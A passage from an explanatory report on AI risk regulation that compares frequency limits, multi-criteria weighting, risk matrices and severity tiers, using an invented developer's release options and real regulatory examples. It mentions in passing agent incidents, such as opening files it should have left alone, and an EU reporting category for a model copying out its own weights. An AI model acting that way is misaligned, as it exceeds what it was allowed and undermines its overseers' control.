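|---|---|---|
| UK transport, slope 1 | 100,000 years | 10 |
| UK 2001 criterion, slope 1 | 1 million years | 100 |
| US rail proposal, slope 1 | 10 million years | 1,000 |
| UK 2001 criterion, slope 2 | 200 million years | 20,000 |
| Swiss installations, slope 1 | 10 billion years | 1 million |
| Swiss installations, slope 2 | 100 billion years | 10 million |

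The developer exceeds every limit in the table, but how much it would have to reduce its risk depends on which limit applies. The biological safeguard described earlier halves the risk. The developer would need the equivalent of about three or four such halvings to meet the first limit, seven to meet the second and 23 to meet the last.

A developer would also have to show that it had met the limit. Evidence that could distinguish a 1-in-100,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million one doesn't exist for biological misuse, and evidence for 1 in 100 billion is hard to imagine. A developer might fail such a limit because its AI was dangerous or only because it couldn't prove that the AI was safe.

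The other two risks don't fit on the graph. The cyberattack could have its own curve, with dollars on the horizontal axis, and its own limit, but the agent incidents could not. AI laws have a related gap. California's SB 53 uses the same number as HSE, 50 people, but doesn't specify a frequency.

### What an AI limit would apply to

HSE applies its limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An AI regulator would have to choose an equivalent unit, and that choice could matter as much as the numerical limit. If all 1,400 British sites had been at the limit, the country could have expected an accident killing 50 or more people about every three and a half years.

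A limit for each model would suit how developers make decisions, because they assess models before release. But a developer with eight models in service could then create eight times the risk permitted for one model.

A limit per user, or per million conversations, would make a popular AI model look safer than a less popular one with the same total risk. The Federal Railroad Administration survey found the same flaw in limits per kilometre of railway, which the Dutch method uses. Suppose two routes, one 10 km long and the other 1,000 km long, each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Per kilometre, the longer route looks 100 times safer, although the expected number of deaths is the same on both. The survey therefore recommends assessing the whole route.

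A limit for each developer is closest to HSE's approach, since it covers everything under one company's control. If ten developers were each allowed a 1-in-a-million chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the industry's total would be about 1 in 100,000. A limit for the whole industry would better reflect the risk the public faces, but the regulator would have to divide it among developers, and each new one would reduce the others' shares.

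Even with a limit for each developer, the regulator has to decide which harms count toward it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that where AI worsens an existing danger, a limit should usually cover only the increase. But it is unclear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include models that competitors have released or are expected to release. If it did, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

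Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period for the limit might suit companies' business cycles, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so an attack that began with this year's model might fall outside that period. They also suggest that the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, whereas the US nuclear industry's societal limit covers people within 50 miles of a plant.

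A workable limit might cover all of a developer's models together and count attacks expected in later years against the year the developer released the model. The regulator could track the industry's total separately and tighten each developer's limit if the total grew.

### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. They argued that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable as well.

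*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of two systems, each limited to 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people. One kills 10 people once in 10 years and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years, so both are at the limit. Together, they kill 10 or more people 0.11 times a year. The limit for the pair should be the sum of the two limits, 2/N, which allows 0.2 such accidents a year, so the pair is at only 55% of its limit.

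The problem is worse if both accidents happen 50% more often. Each system is then 50% over its limit and intolerable on its own. But the two are tolerable when assessed as one system, because together they kill 10 or more people 0.165 times a year, below the limit of 0.2, and 100 or more people 0.015 times a year, below the limit of 0.02.

This happens because whether a system passes depends only on the point on its curve that is worst relative to the limit. The first system's worst point is at 10 deaths and the second's is at 100, so these points don't add when the systems are combined. Expected deaths do add, so the two systems in the original example, which each cause one expected death a year, together cause two.

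Judging a system by its worst point also ignores the rest of the curve. Høj compares two systems under a limit of 0.01/N. One has a single possible accident, and its curve touches the limit once. The other can have accidents of many sizes, and its curve touches the limit at every whole number of deaths. Both are just tolerable, but the first causes 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second causes 0.075.

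HSE accepted in 2001 that the method had drawbacks, but argued that it was helpful "in the absence of much else" if people used it sensibly. Inconsistency does less damage when a limit only prompts closer scrutiny, as in the UK and the Netherlands. This defence would not help an AI regulator that used an F-N limit to block a release automatically.

Evans and Verlander preferred minimising expected disutility, a measure of average harm that can give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would. This would be consistent, but the regulator would have to decide how much extra weight to give, if any, the same choice it makes when it sets the slope of a frequency limit. With no extra weight, the rule would be no stricter about catastrophes than a count of expected deaths.

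Minimising average harm also doesn't set an upper limit on it. A regulator could add one by capping expected deaths, as the FAA caps expected casualties for rocket launches. The calculations would be consistent, but the cap would not treat one large accident differently from many small ones with the same expected deaths.

An AI regulator could use a limit on expected deaths to add up risks and an F-N limit to restrict catastrophes. It would need to specify in advance which models it assesses together. Otherwise a developer that failed the F-N limit with two separate models might pass by presenting them as one system.

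## Weighing harms with multi-criteria decision analysis

Frequency limits count only deaths, but releasing an AI model can also affect property, people's rights and human control over the system. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for such choices, in which analysts score each option on several criteria, then combine or compare the scores. Whether the result is meaningful depends partly on whether people can compare such different harms.

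### Incommensurable and incomparable harms

Two items are incommensurable if they "lack a common measure", as Ruth Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. Incomparability is a stronger claim, that nobody can rank the items at all. Someone can be certain that an attack that kills 10,000 people is worse than an agent opening a file it should have left alone, without knowing how many times worse. Those harms would be incommensurable but comparable.

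Philosophers do not use the words consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that Joseph Raz treats the two as synonyms, and means by both that neither item is better and that they are not equally good. Raz's example is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. It leads to what Chang calls the small-improvement argument:

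1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good either, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it the better choice.

The same can happen with harms. Suppose one AI model would cause 50 deaths and another would wrongly stop 100,000 people from voting. Someone who cannot say which is worse probably still could not say which is worse if the first model would cause 49 deaths instead of 50.

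One objection is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Even if we know how many hairs a man has, there may be no definite answer as to whether he is bald. Likewise, one career might be better than, worse than or equal to the other, with no definite answer as to which. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. Other philosophers think we may not know enough about the two careers to tell which is better.

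Chang accepts the argument but denies that it shows incomparability. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for cases such as the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She argues that Michelangelo is comparable to Mozart because a very bad sculptor clearly is, and a series of small improvements leads from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. No small improvement should make a comparison impossible.

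Research could find the right exchange rate between deaths and lost votes only if such a rate exists and is merely unknown. On the other views, no rate within a certain range is mistaken, so a regulator has to choose one.

### Scores and swing weights

The best-known form of MCDA is the additive method, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. The analyst scores each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results:

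Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the option's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. The weights sum to 1. The formula is valid only if the value of an improvement on one criterion does not depend on the option's scores on the others. This could fail for AI, for example if losing control of agents matters more when they can also help make weapons.

Suppose the example developer is choosing how to release a new model. Three options here are variations on hosted and gated access, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the strategies open to developers. Under public access, anyone can use the model on the developer's servers. Monitored access is the same, except that staff read suspicious conversations. Under vetted access, only approved organisations can use the model, but they connect it to their own systems and let agents run with little supervision. All the figures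 are invented.

| Harm per year | Public | Monitored | Vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected cyber damage | $20 million | $18 million | $16 million |
| People wrongly locked out or whose private conversations leak | 200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Control over agents | middling | best | worst |

The best option on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the third falls in proportion between them. Control has no good unit, so a panel of experts scores it directly. Public access gets 60 because the panel judges that the step from vetted to public access is 1.5 times as large as the step from public to monitored. MCDA can therefore include a harm that nobody can count, if people are willing to judge how large the differences between options are.

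The weights come from a procedure called swing weighting. Panel members imagine an option that is worst on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. They give that change, or swing, 100 points and rate the other swings relative to it. A panel concerned mainly with physical safety might give 100 points to deaths, 40 to damage, 40 to control and 20 to rights. A panel concerned more with civil liberties might give 100 to rights, 75 to control, 50 to deaths and 25 to damage. Dividing each criterion's points by the panel's total gives the weights.

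| Criterion | Public | Monitored | Vetted | Safety panel's weight | Liberties panel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 75 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Damage | 0 | 50 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Rights | 100 | 0 | 40 | 10% | 40% |
| Control | 60 | 100 | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| **Total, safety panel** | 22 | 67.5 | 74 | | |
| **Total, liberties panel** | 58 | 50 | 46 | | |

The liberties panel's ranking is exactly the reverse of the safety panel's. The two panels agree on every fact and use the same scores.

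### The exchange rates inside the weights

Swing weights imply an exchange rate between money and every other criterion. The safety panel gives a weight of 20% to a $4 million reduction in damage, so each percentage point is worth $200,000. It gives 50% to averting 0.8 deaths, so that swing is worth $10 million, or $12.5 million per death averted.

| Harm | Safety panel | Liberties panel |
|---|---|---|
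| One expected death | $12.5 million | $10 million |
| One person locked out or exposed | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Control falling from best to worst | $4 million | $12 million |

The panels nearly agree on the value of a death. They disagree about rights and control, which is easier to see in these rates than in the weights. Under the safety panel's rates, vetted access beats public access by 52 points, or $10.4 million a year. A cost-benefit analysis using the same prices would give the same answer. The additive method therefore still uses a common scale of loss, which it builds from people's answers to its questions.

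Swing weighting still has the advantage of asking about specific changes. Few people could put a price on control over AI agents, but more may be able to say whether a specific improvement in control matters more than a specific reduction in deaths. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls swing weighting the critical element in making trade-offs.

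The method goes wrong if people weight criteria by general importance and ignore the size of the swing. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option that matches public access except that it would cause 10 expected deaths a year. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the scale for deaths, so the other three options now score between 92 and 100 on that criterion. If the safety panel keeps its 50% weight because it thinks deaths matter most, its implied value of a death drops from $12.5 million to about $1 million, and monitored access overtakes vetted access by 79 points to 74. A developer could add such an option to get the result it wants. The panel can prevent this by recalculating the weights whenever the range changes, or by fixing the exchange rates directly.

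A regulator couldn't base a proportional charge on the totals, because a score of 0 means only "worst of these options". The four criteria also cover only harms, so if the developer added the option of releasing nothing, that option would score best under any weights. A fair comparison would need criteria for the model's benefits.

### Comparing options pair by pair

Outranking methods are designed to avoid exchange rates. The best known is ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy developed in France in the 1960s. It compares options two at a time and treats the weights as votes. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that together have enough votes, and if it isn't so much worse on any other criterion that a veto applies.

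Suppose the safety panel's weights count as votes, an option needs 60% of them to outrank another, and a veto stops it from outranking any option that scores more than 50 points higher on control. Monitored access outranks public access with 90% of the votes. Vetted access has 80% against monitored access and 70% against public access, but the veto blocks it both times. Neither of those options has enough votes to outrank vetted access. The developer can drop public access but gets no ranking between monitored and vetted access. That result is accurate if the two are incomparable, but it doesn't tell the developer which to choose.

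The votes can also go in a circle. With the liberties panel's weights and no veto, vetted access beats monitored access with 70% of the votes, monitored beats public with 60%, and public beats vetted with 70%. ELECTRE usually treats options in a circle as tied.

Outranking suits decisions where a good result on one criterion shouldn't make up for a terrible one on another. But the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, warns that these methods only rank options and don't produce a measure of benefit to compare with a separate cost estimate. A regulator could use them to choose between release options but not to decide whether the better one is worth an extra $5 million.

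*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) uses no weights. Each stakeholder in an AI release has a minimum standard and only accepts or rejects an algorithm's proposals. The algorithm looks for a choice that everyone accepts, which can be a lottery over several options, or establishes that none exists.

In the example, suppose one stakeholder accepts at most 0.5 expected deaths a year, another at most 900 people locked out or exposed, and a third a control score of at least 50. Each release option fails one of these standards. But a lottery with a 50% chance of monitored access and a 25% chance of each of the others meets all three, with averages of 0.5 deaths, 850 people and a control score of 65. This requires no exchange rate between the harms, but it assumes that stakeholders care about averages. A stakeholder who rejected public access because it would cause one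 expected death a year may still object if the lottery selects it, even though the chance was only 25%.

### Four rankings at the EPA

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems without combining their different kinds of harm. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare", which covered effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. The participants counted only the risk that remained under existing controls, and often relied on their own judgement because data were missing.

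The four lists ranked the same problems differently. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *EPA Staff Ranks Environmental Problems According to Danger* (1987), indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals ranked high for both kinds of health risk but low for ecological and welfare risk. Global warming and the physical alteration of wetlands and estuaries ranked high for ecological risk but low for health risk. Only a few problems, such as common air pollutants and the thinning ozone layer, ranked high on three lists or medium on all four.

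The separate lists were still useful. Risks from contaminated groundwater ranked consistently low. The agency was putting major effort into relatively low-risk problems such as abandoned waste sites and leaking underground tanks, and paid little attention to radon and global warming. The staff pointed out that the effort on low-risk problems wasn't necessarily a mistake, since it may have kept some of the risks low. The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the rankings.

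In 1989 the EPA's new head asked its Science Advisory Board to merge, as far as possible, the two health lists into one and the ecological and welfare lists into another. The board's 39-member committee found that it could not fully rank either set of problems. According to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), one subcommittee sorted ecological and welfare problems into high, medium and low groups, and the other named the four health problems with the strongest evidence of high risk.

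Missing data caused much of the difficulty. The board also objected that the staff had defined the problems to match the agency's laws and programmes, so the original list compared unlike things, such as pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people exposed. The list omitted habitat loss, which the board considered among the most serious ecological risks. An AI regulator that built its list of risks from existing statutes could leave similar gaps.

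Value judgements were the other difficulty. The board asked whether a risk to old people was more or less serious than a risk to infants, and whether cancer was worse than harm to reproduction. It concluded that subjective values "always will — and should" influence such rankings. It then advised the EPA to give ecological risk as much importance as human health risk, which is itself a weighting, though a vague one. The board denied that this advice implied anything about the relative value of human and animal life.

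All ten EPA regional offices later completed their own comparative risk studies, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

### Ten criteria in the Netherlands

The Dutch government went further and combined its criteria, using a method it approved in 2007. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010) describes the method. Experts write a scenario, such as a flood, pandemic or cyberattack, and estimate its impact on ten criteria. These include deaths, economic costs, environmental damage, loss of territory and violation of the democratic system, so the method covers several harms that AI risk models leave out.

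Both men also helped write a 2012 user's guide, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*. For each criterion, experts choose a label from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). By default, each label is worth three times the one below, so an E equals 81 As, and all ten criteria have equal weight. The government publishes a diagram that plots each scenario by its total impact and likelihood, and the 2012 version had more than 40 scenarios.

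The analysts routinely check how much the results depend on these choices. One check changes the values assigned to the labels, since the guide calls those values a methodological choice. Changing them can reverse a ranking, as with any numbered tiers. The table compares two hypothetical scenarios, one catastrophic on a single criterion and harmless on the rest, and the other rated a middling C on all ten.

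| Value of each label | One E | Ten Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Three times the one below | 81 | 90 |
| Ten times the one below | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Another check gives equal weight to the five national interests that the criteria represent. Because three of the ten criteria concern physical safety and only one concerns the economy, this doubles the weight of economic costs from 10% to 20% and cuts the weight of deaths from 10% to about 7%. The default weights are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how many criteria the designers gave each interest.

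The analysts also apply four sets of weights meant to reflect the different values in Dutch society. The justice ministry's research centre could not confirm that the weights do this, but the analysts kept them to spot scenarios that would matter much more to people with particular values.

The method never multiplies impact by likelihood. According to the guide, a single number would suggest too much precision and hide the difference between a rare disaster and a common nuisance. A later version, the *National Risk Assessment* (2019) from NCTV, the government's security coordinator, covers six national interests and still keeps impact and likelihood separate. Spending doesn't follow automatically from the rankings. Analysts use them to examine what the country lacks, and the cabinet chooses which capabilities to strengthen.

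### Recent work on AI harms

Researchers have begun to apply parts of this approach to AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated risks from a list of 24, each judging severity only for risks they knew about. The study rates severity across ten areas of harm and raises the question of how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Setting swing weights would require answering such questions, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to do that.

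*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) compares different kinds of harm using a table of six severity levels. The levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and each level also lists equivalent dollar damage, job losses and social disruption. For instance, twenty deaths are on the same level as significant riots and violence in several cities. These equivalences are exchange rates between harms, but very rough ones, because each level covers such a wide range.

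Two other methods rank harms by how unevenly they are distributed. *AI Harmonics* (2025) needs only an ordering of severity levels, and measures how concentrated each type of harm is at particular levels. Political and economic harms were the most concentrated in its database of incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to several measures of severity at once. Using a different database, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

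Both papers present concentration as a guide to priorities, but concentration doesn't measure the amount of harm. The ordinary Gini index stays the same if every value doubles, so a type of harm could become twice as bad without moving up the ranking. The method avoids exchange rates between harms because it doesn't compare how large they are.

### Scrutiny or disguise

Supporters of MCDA argue that officials weigh deaths against money and rights anyway, and that explicit weights let outsiders see how. *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that breaking a decision into steps brings structure to problems that people would otherwise compare only "in political or intuitive terms". In the release example, a civil liberties group could challenge the safety panel's figure of $2,000 per person more easily than a developer's statement that it had "carefully balanced" safety and privacy.

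Critics reply that the method makes political choices look technical. Someone has to choose the criteria, the range of options and the value of each label before any panel discusses weights, and each of those choices can reverse the result. Most readers will see only the totals, 74 against 67.5. Critics of the Dutch assessment complain that it involves too few of the people affected and forces very different scenarios into one comparison.

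People also use and contest published numbers in later disputes. Louisiana State University's law site, which hosts the 1987 EPA report, describes it as having become a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental rules. *On the Use of Multi-Criteria Analysis in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Janssen, 2001) describes how opponents in the Netherlands have challenged the results of a multi-criteria analysis in court. The Dutch public health institute RIVM considers both MCDA and cost-benefit analysis useful mainly for the information they produce, and "no 'cure all'".

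The critics are right that a weighted total cannot settle a decision by itself, but their argument is stronger against a secret or single set of weights than against the method. A developer that chose its own weights could almost always find some that favoured the release it had already planned. A regulator could reduce that danger by fixing the criteria in advance, publishing how much of one harm the weights treat as equal to a given amount of another, and requiring results under weights chosen by people who disagree. In the example, both panels would then see that they disagreed about how to weigh a privacy violation against a loss of control, and an official accountable to the public would have to decide that question.

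## Ordinal severity tiers

A regulator can avoid choosing weights by defining levels of risk and attaching duties to each. It describes the harm at each level, and an assessor picks the description that best fits a given risk. A "high" rating might require an outside audit, for example, and a "critical" one might block a release.

Ranked severity tiers are enough for setting risk-based requirements, because the regulator only needs to know whether a risk has reached a given tier. Problems arise when people calculate with the tier labels, as they often do in risk matrices.

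### Arithmetic in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with tiers of likelihood along one side and tiers of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. Many organisations number the tiers from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 scores 5. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 3 scores 9, so it looks almost twice as bad.

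Whether it is worse depends on the size of the steps. Suppose each step on either scale is a tenfold increase.

| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Sum | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 in 100,000 a year) | 5 ($100 million) | 5 | 6 | $1,000 |
| 2 (1 in 10,000 a year) | 4 ($10 million) | 8 | 6 | $1,000 |
| 3 (1 in 1,000 a year) | 3 ($1 million) | 9 | 6 | $1,000 |

The three risks have the same expected loss, but the rarest and most severe one has the lowest product. Multiplying tier numbers gives higher scores to risks in the middle of the grid and understates rare catastrophes.

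Adding the numbers works here because they count tenfold steps, which makes them logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But both scales must have the same step. If each severity step were a hundredfold increase, the first risk would have 100 times the expected loss of the last, and their sums would still be equal. An assessor therefore has to know the size of every step before combining scores. Anyone who knows that already has a scale of loss and could multiply the probability by the loss directly.

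The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on safety management includes an example matrix whose numbers imply risk ratios that its verbal ratings don't support. Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, points out that the numbers make a "remote" but "hazardous" event twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one.

### Cox's objections

Risk matrices can mislead even if nobody multiplies the scores. Cox (2008) concluded in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If each tier spans a factor of ten, a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 9% chance of losing $9 million can fall in the same cell, although their expected losses are $12,100 and $810,000.

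A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose it divides probability into two tiers at 50% and severity into two tiers at $500,000. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is low on both scales, so it gets the lowest rating. A 10% chance of losing $650,000 is high on severity, so it gets a middle rating. But the first risk has an expected loss of $140,000, and the second only $65,000.

Cox found that when severe events tend to be rare and frequent ones mild, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. The example developer's risks follow this pattern, since agent incidents are frequent and a biological attack is rare.

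Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, describes a minimum condition for risk matrices that Cox called weak consistency. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. The lowest likelihood tier usually starts at zero, so each of its cells includes risks close to zero and none can be red, however severe the harm. A regulator that wanted a red rating for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack would need to add tiers for rarer events, so that the attack was no longer in the lowest tier.

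Cox also concluded that the ratings cannot guide efficient spending on safeguards. They leave out what a safeguard costs and, like fees set by tier, fall only when the risk crosses a boundary.

### Disagreement between assessors

Cox also warned that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. David Ball and John Watt tested this in 2013 with hazards from public leisure activities. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the differences remained large after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt attributed the disagreement to people's beliefs and worldviews, so clearer instructions might not remove it.

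Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu and colleagues, who found that people understood verbal descriptions of risk very differently even when given guidelines on what the terms meant. The same post reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. If so, a five-tier scale often sorts risks into little more than two groups.

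This clustering, known as centering bias, is one of several flaws in risk matrices listed in a review in JPT, a petroleum industry journal. Engineers have recommended matrices despite these flaws. The reviewers found 30 papers published since 2000 that promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one.

Talbot, a risk practitioner, agrees with Cox that people should use matrices cautiously, but objects that Cox's example tables define their tiers badly. Better definitions would probably reduce disagreement, but they would not prevent range compression or ranking errors, which occur in the dollar examples above even though every boundary is an exact number.

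Other defenders value matrices as an aid to discussion. A team can complete one in an afternoon, and two people who put a hazard in different cells discover that they made different assumptions. This is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting but a weaker one to use it in a regulation, because a company that faces a costly duty if its risk is "high" will argue for "moderate", and a vague description makes that easier.

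Critics disagree about what should replace risk matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods. For AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported a more moderate view from a meeting on risk tiers, which favoured numerical estimates where modelling is possible and systematic qualitative modelling elsewhere. This is more realistic because nobody can yet give a credible number for loss of control.

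### Tiers in AI rules

The EU AI Act has four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Each has its own requirements, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes. Lawmakers did most of the sorting, by type of use. The Act bans some kinds of social scoring, treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, and requires most chatbots only to disclose that they are machines. A supplier mainly has to compare its product with the lists, which leaves less room for disagreement than estimating harm. Nobody has to combine the classes when a product falls into two of them. A chatbot that screens job applicants, for example, has to meet both sets of duties.

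The EU's code of practice for the most capable models (Samwald et al.) leaves more to the developer. Under Measure 3.4, developers may use a pair of labels, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, as well as the single labels and euro ranges described earlier.

Expected loss can be calculated only from the numerical ranges. A 1% to 5% chance of €10 million to €100 million in damage gives an expected loss between €100,000 and €5 million, while the labels "unlikely" and "high" give no such range. Two developers could therefore report the same risk in forms that the EU's AI Office could not compare.

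The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, sorted risks by type but did not grade them. The second, in 2025, introduced five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The third came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Korean news article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, from OhmyNews, reports that the third version has five levels of risk and detailed rules for each industry.

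*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by the Chinese standards committee TC260, grades risk by where an application is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. All three affect how much harm a system could do, but none measures harm. The framework also covers a wider range of risks than most Western lists. It counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk, so a "major" risk in China might not appear in a European assessment.

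A separate Chinese draft standard grades AI applications by the probability and severity of harm in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics. According to China Briefing, the highest applicable level determines the overall level. This avoids adding tiers together, but it gives an application with five "major" risks the same rating as an application with one. Applying the rule also means assuming that a "major" risk to people's thinking deserves the same treatment as a "major" risk to their lives.

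China Briefing translates the standard's middle levels as "general" and "relatively serious". SESEC appears to translate the same Chinese terms as "moderate" and "considerable". An English reader could easily think "relatively serious" is worse than "considerable".

### Severity in incident reports

Rules on reporting AI incidents also sort harms by severity. In 2024 the OECD distinguished between AI incidents, serious incidents and disasters. Its "serious" tier includes a person's death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious violations of human rights. One death and a thousand deaths could both be in that tier, unless the larger event disrupted a whole community enough to count as a disaster.

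The EU's code sets deadlines for a developer's first report on a serious incident that involves its model:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

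Reporting deadlines more plausibly reflect urgency than severity, because authorities may still be able to contain a data breach. Ranking incidents by deadline would place a data breach above a death, so a regulator should not use deadlines to decide which incidents matter most.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, uses a more detailed scale, which it developed from work by CSET, the Georgetown centre, and the researcher Simon Mylius. The scale has five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. The upper three levels look like this for three of them:

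| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse |

The group told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. An event with 90 deaths, $90 million in losses and voter suppression would therefore be rated "substantial", the same as an event with one death and no other harm. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because the "severe" range stops at $10 billion and the next range starts at $100 billion.

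### Making "critical" mean the same in every domain

MIT FutureTech's scale puts deaths and dollars on the same levels, but not at a consistent rate. The "severe" level starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death. It ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death. Anyone who values a life at more than $10,000 would consider 1 million deaths worse than a $10 billion loss.

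For "critical" to mean the same in two domains, the harm at the tier's boundary has to be equally bad in both. Setting such boundaries means deciding, at each one, how much of one kind of harm is as bad as a given amount of another. Raman and colleagues collected existing practices and left it to groups of stakeholders to combine them, choosing not to recommend a standardised severity scale for AI.

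The UK government's National Risk Register shows what a calibrated scale can look like. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario and score its effects, including deaths, economic cost, disruption to services and damage to the environment. They then combine the scores into an overall impact level. The 2023 edition gave these ranges for deaths and economic cost:

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
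|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | billions |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The register's likelihood levels have boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The boundaries for both likelihood and deaths rise fivefold at each step, so adding the two levels gives a rough ranking by expected deaths. The ranking is rough because two risks in the same cell can differ in expected deaths by a factor of 25, or more if the cell is in an open-ended tier.

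The economic thresholds rise tenfold at each step, faster than the death thresholds, so the implied value of a death rises too. Level 2 starts at nine deaths or about £10 million, roughly £1.1 million per death. Level 5 starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which is £10 million per death. The difference may come from a preference for round numbers, but it still affects which disasters count as equally severe.

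For the example developer, a biological attack would have an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. A $2 billion cyberattack would have an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3, because a 1-in-100 yearly chance comes to between 2% and 5% over two to five years. Multiplying the levels gives 5 and 12, so the cyberattack looks more than twice as risky. Adding them gives 6 and 7, but even this comparison is doubtful, because a step in impact, measured in money, differs in size from a step in likelihood. The 40 agent incidents would have the highest likelihood, but officials would have to decide the impact level of an average incident.

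The register's top level is also too broad for AI. An attack that killed 10,000 people and one that killed 10 million would both have an impact of 5. A scale for AI would need several more levels above 1,000 deaths, each matched to an equally bad economic loss. The 2023 register described AI as a chronic risk and did not place it on the matrix.

A regulator could publish boundaries like these for deaths and money, and let people challenge the exchange rates they imply. It could not yet do this for loss of control, because there is no agreement on how much of it is as bad as 1,000 deaths. It could still attach duties to severity tiers for loss of control, as AI companies do with capability levels, provided it does not treat a "critical" rating there as equal to a "critical" rating in another domain.

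## Separate capability thresholds for each domain

Leading AI companies already tie safety requirements to levels of capability. They set these capability thresholds separately for each domain, so they don't have to compare a biological risk with a cyber risk. They test every major new model against the thresholds and add safeguards where the model crosses one.

### From a threat model to a safeguard

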